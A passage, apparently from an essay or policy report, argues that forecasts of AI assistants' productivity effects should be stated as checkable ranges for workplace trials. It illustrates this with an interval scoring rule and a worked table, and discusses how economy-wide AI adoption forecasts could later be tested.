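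### Forecasts that can be scored

Since GDP is such a noisy test, forecasters should commit to numbers that a trial can check within months. A department planning a trial for 2027 could write down something like this:

*Between 1 February and 31 July 2027, staff who win a licence by lottery will spend 5 to 25 minutes less a day on email, documents and meeting notes than staff who lose, if 25% to 40% of the winners use the assistant on an average working day. We are 80% confident of this range.*

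The wording fixes the dates, the level of use, the range and the comparison group. It should also specify the product version and the free chatbots both groups can use. A forecaster who expects much higher use can add a second range for 60% use. If the Tony Blair Institute had in 2024 given a figure for 30% use as well as one for full use, the first large trial could have tested it.

The department should publish the forecast, including the value of each input, before it hands out licences. A forecast of 60% use and a 12.5% net saving gives the same 14 minutes as one of 30% use and a 25% net saving. If the department forecasts the first and the trial finds the second, the total was right by luck, and a forecaster who saw only the total would misjudge a later trial with a better tool or more training.

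Statisticians have a standard rule for scoring a range. For an 80% range, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose the trial finds a saving of 14 minutes:

| Forecast range, minutes a day | Width | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 0 to 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 70 to 100 | 30 | 560 | 590 |

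The rule rewards a narrow range only if the result falls inside it. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a good forecaster's 80% range should still miss one time in five, and the trial has its own margin of error. A government would learn whose ranges to trust if it ran ten trials and kept every forecast.

The assumptions behind economy-wide forecasts can be checked in the same way. Cunningham (2025) compiled a table of growth forecasts that lists each one's date and assumptions, which makes later comparison much easier. The OECD's scenarios go further by giving adoption rates for 2034 and a path for reaching them, so a survey in 2028 or 2030 could show whether firms are adopting AI along the path of electricity or of mobile phones. For Britain, Filippucci and colleagues had no comparable survey of firms' AI use, so they estimated the current rate from the country's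 skills, industries and digital infrastructure. Nobody can check that part of the forecast until the ONS measures AI use the way other countries do.
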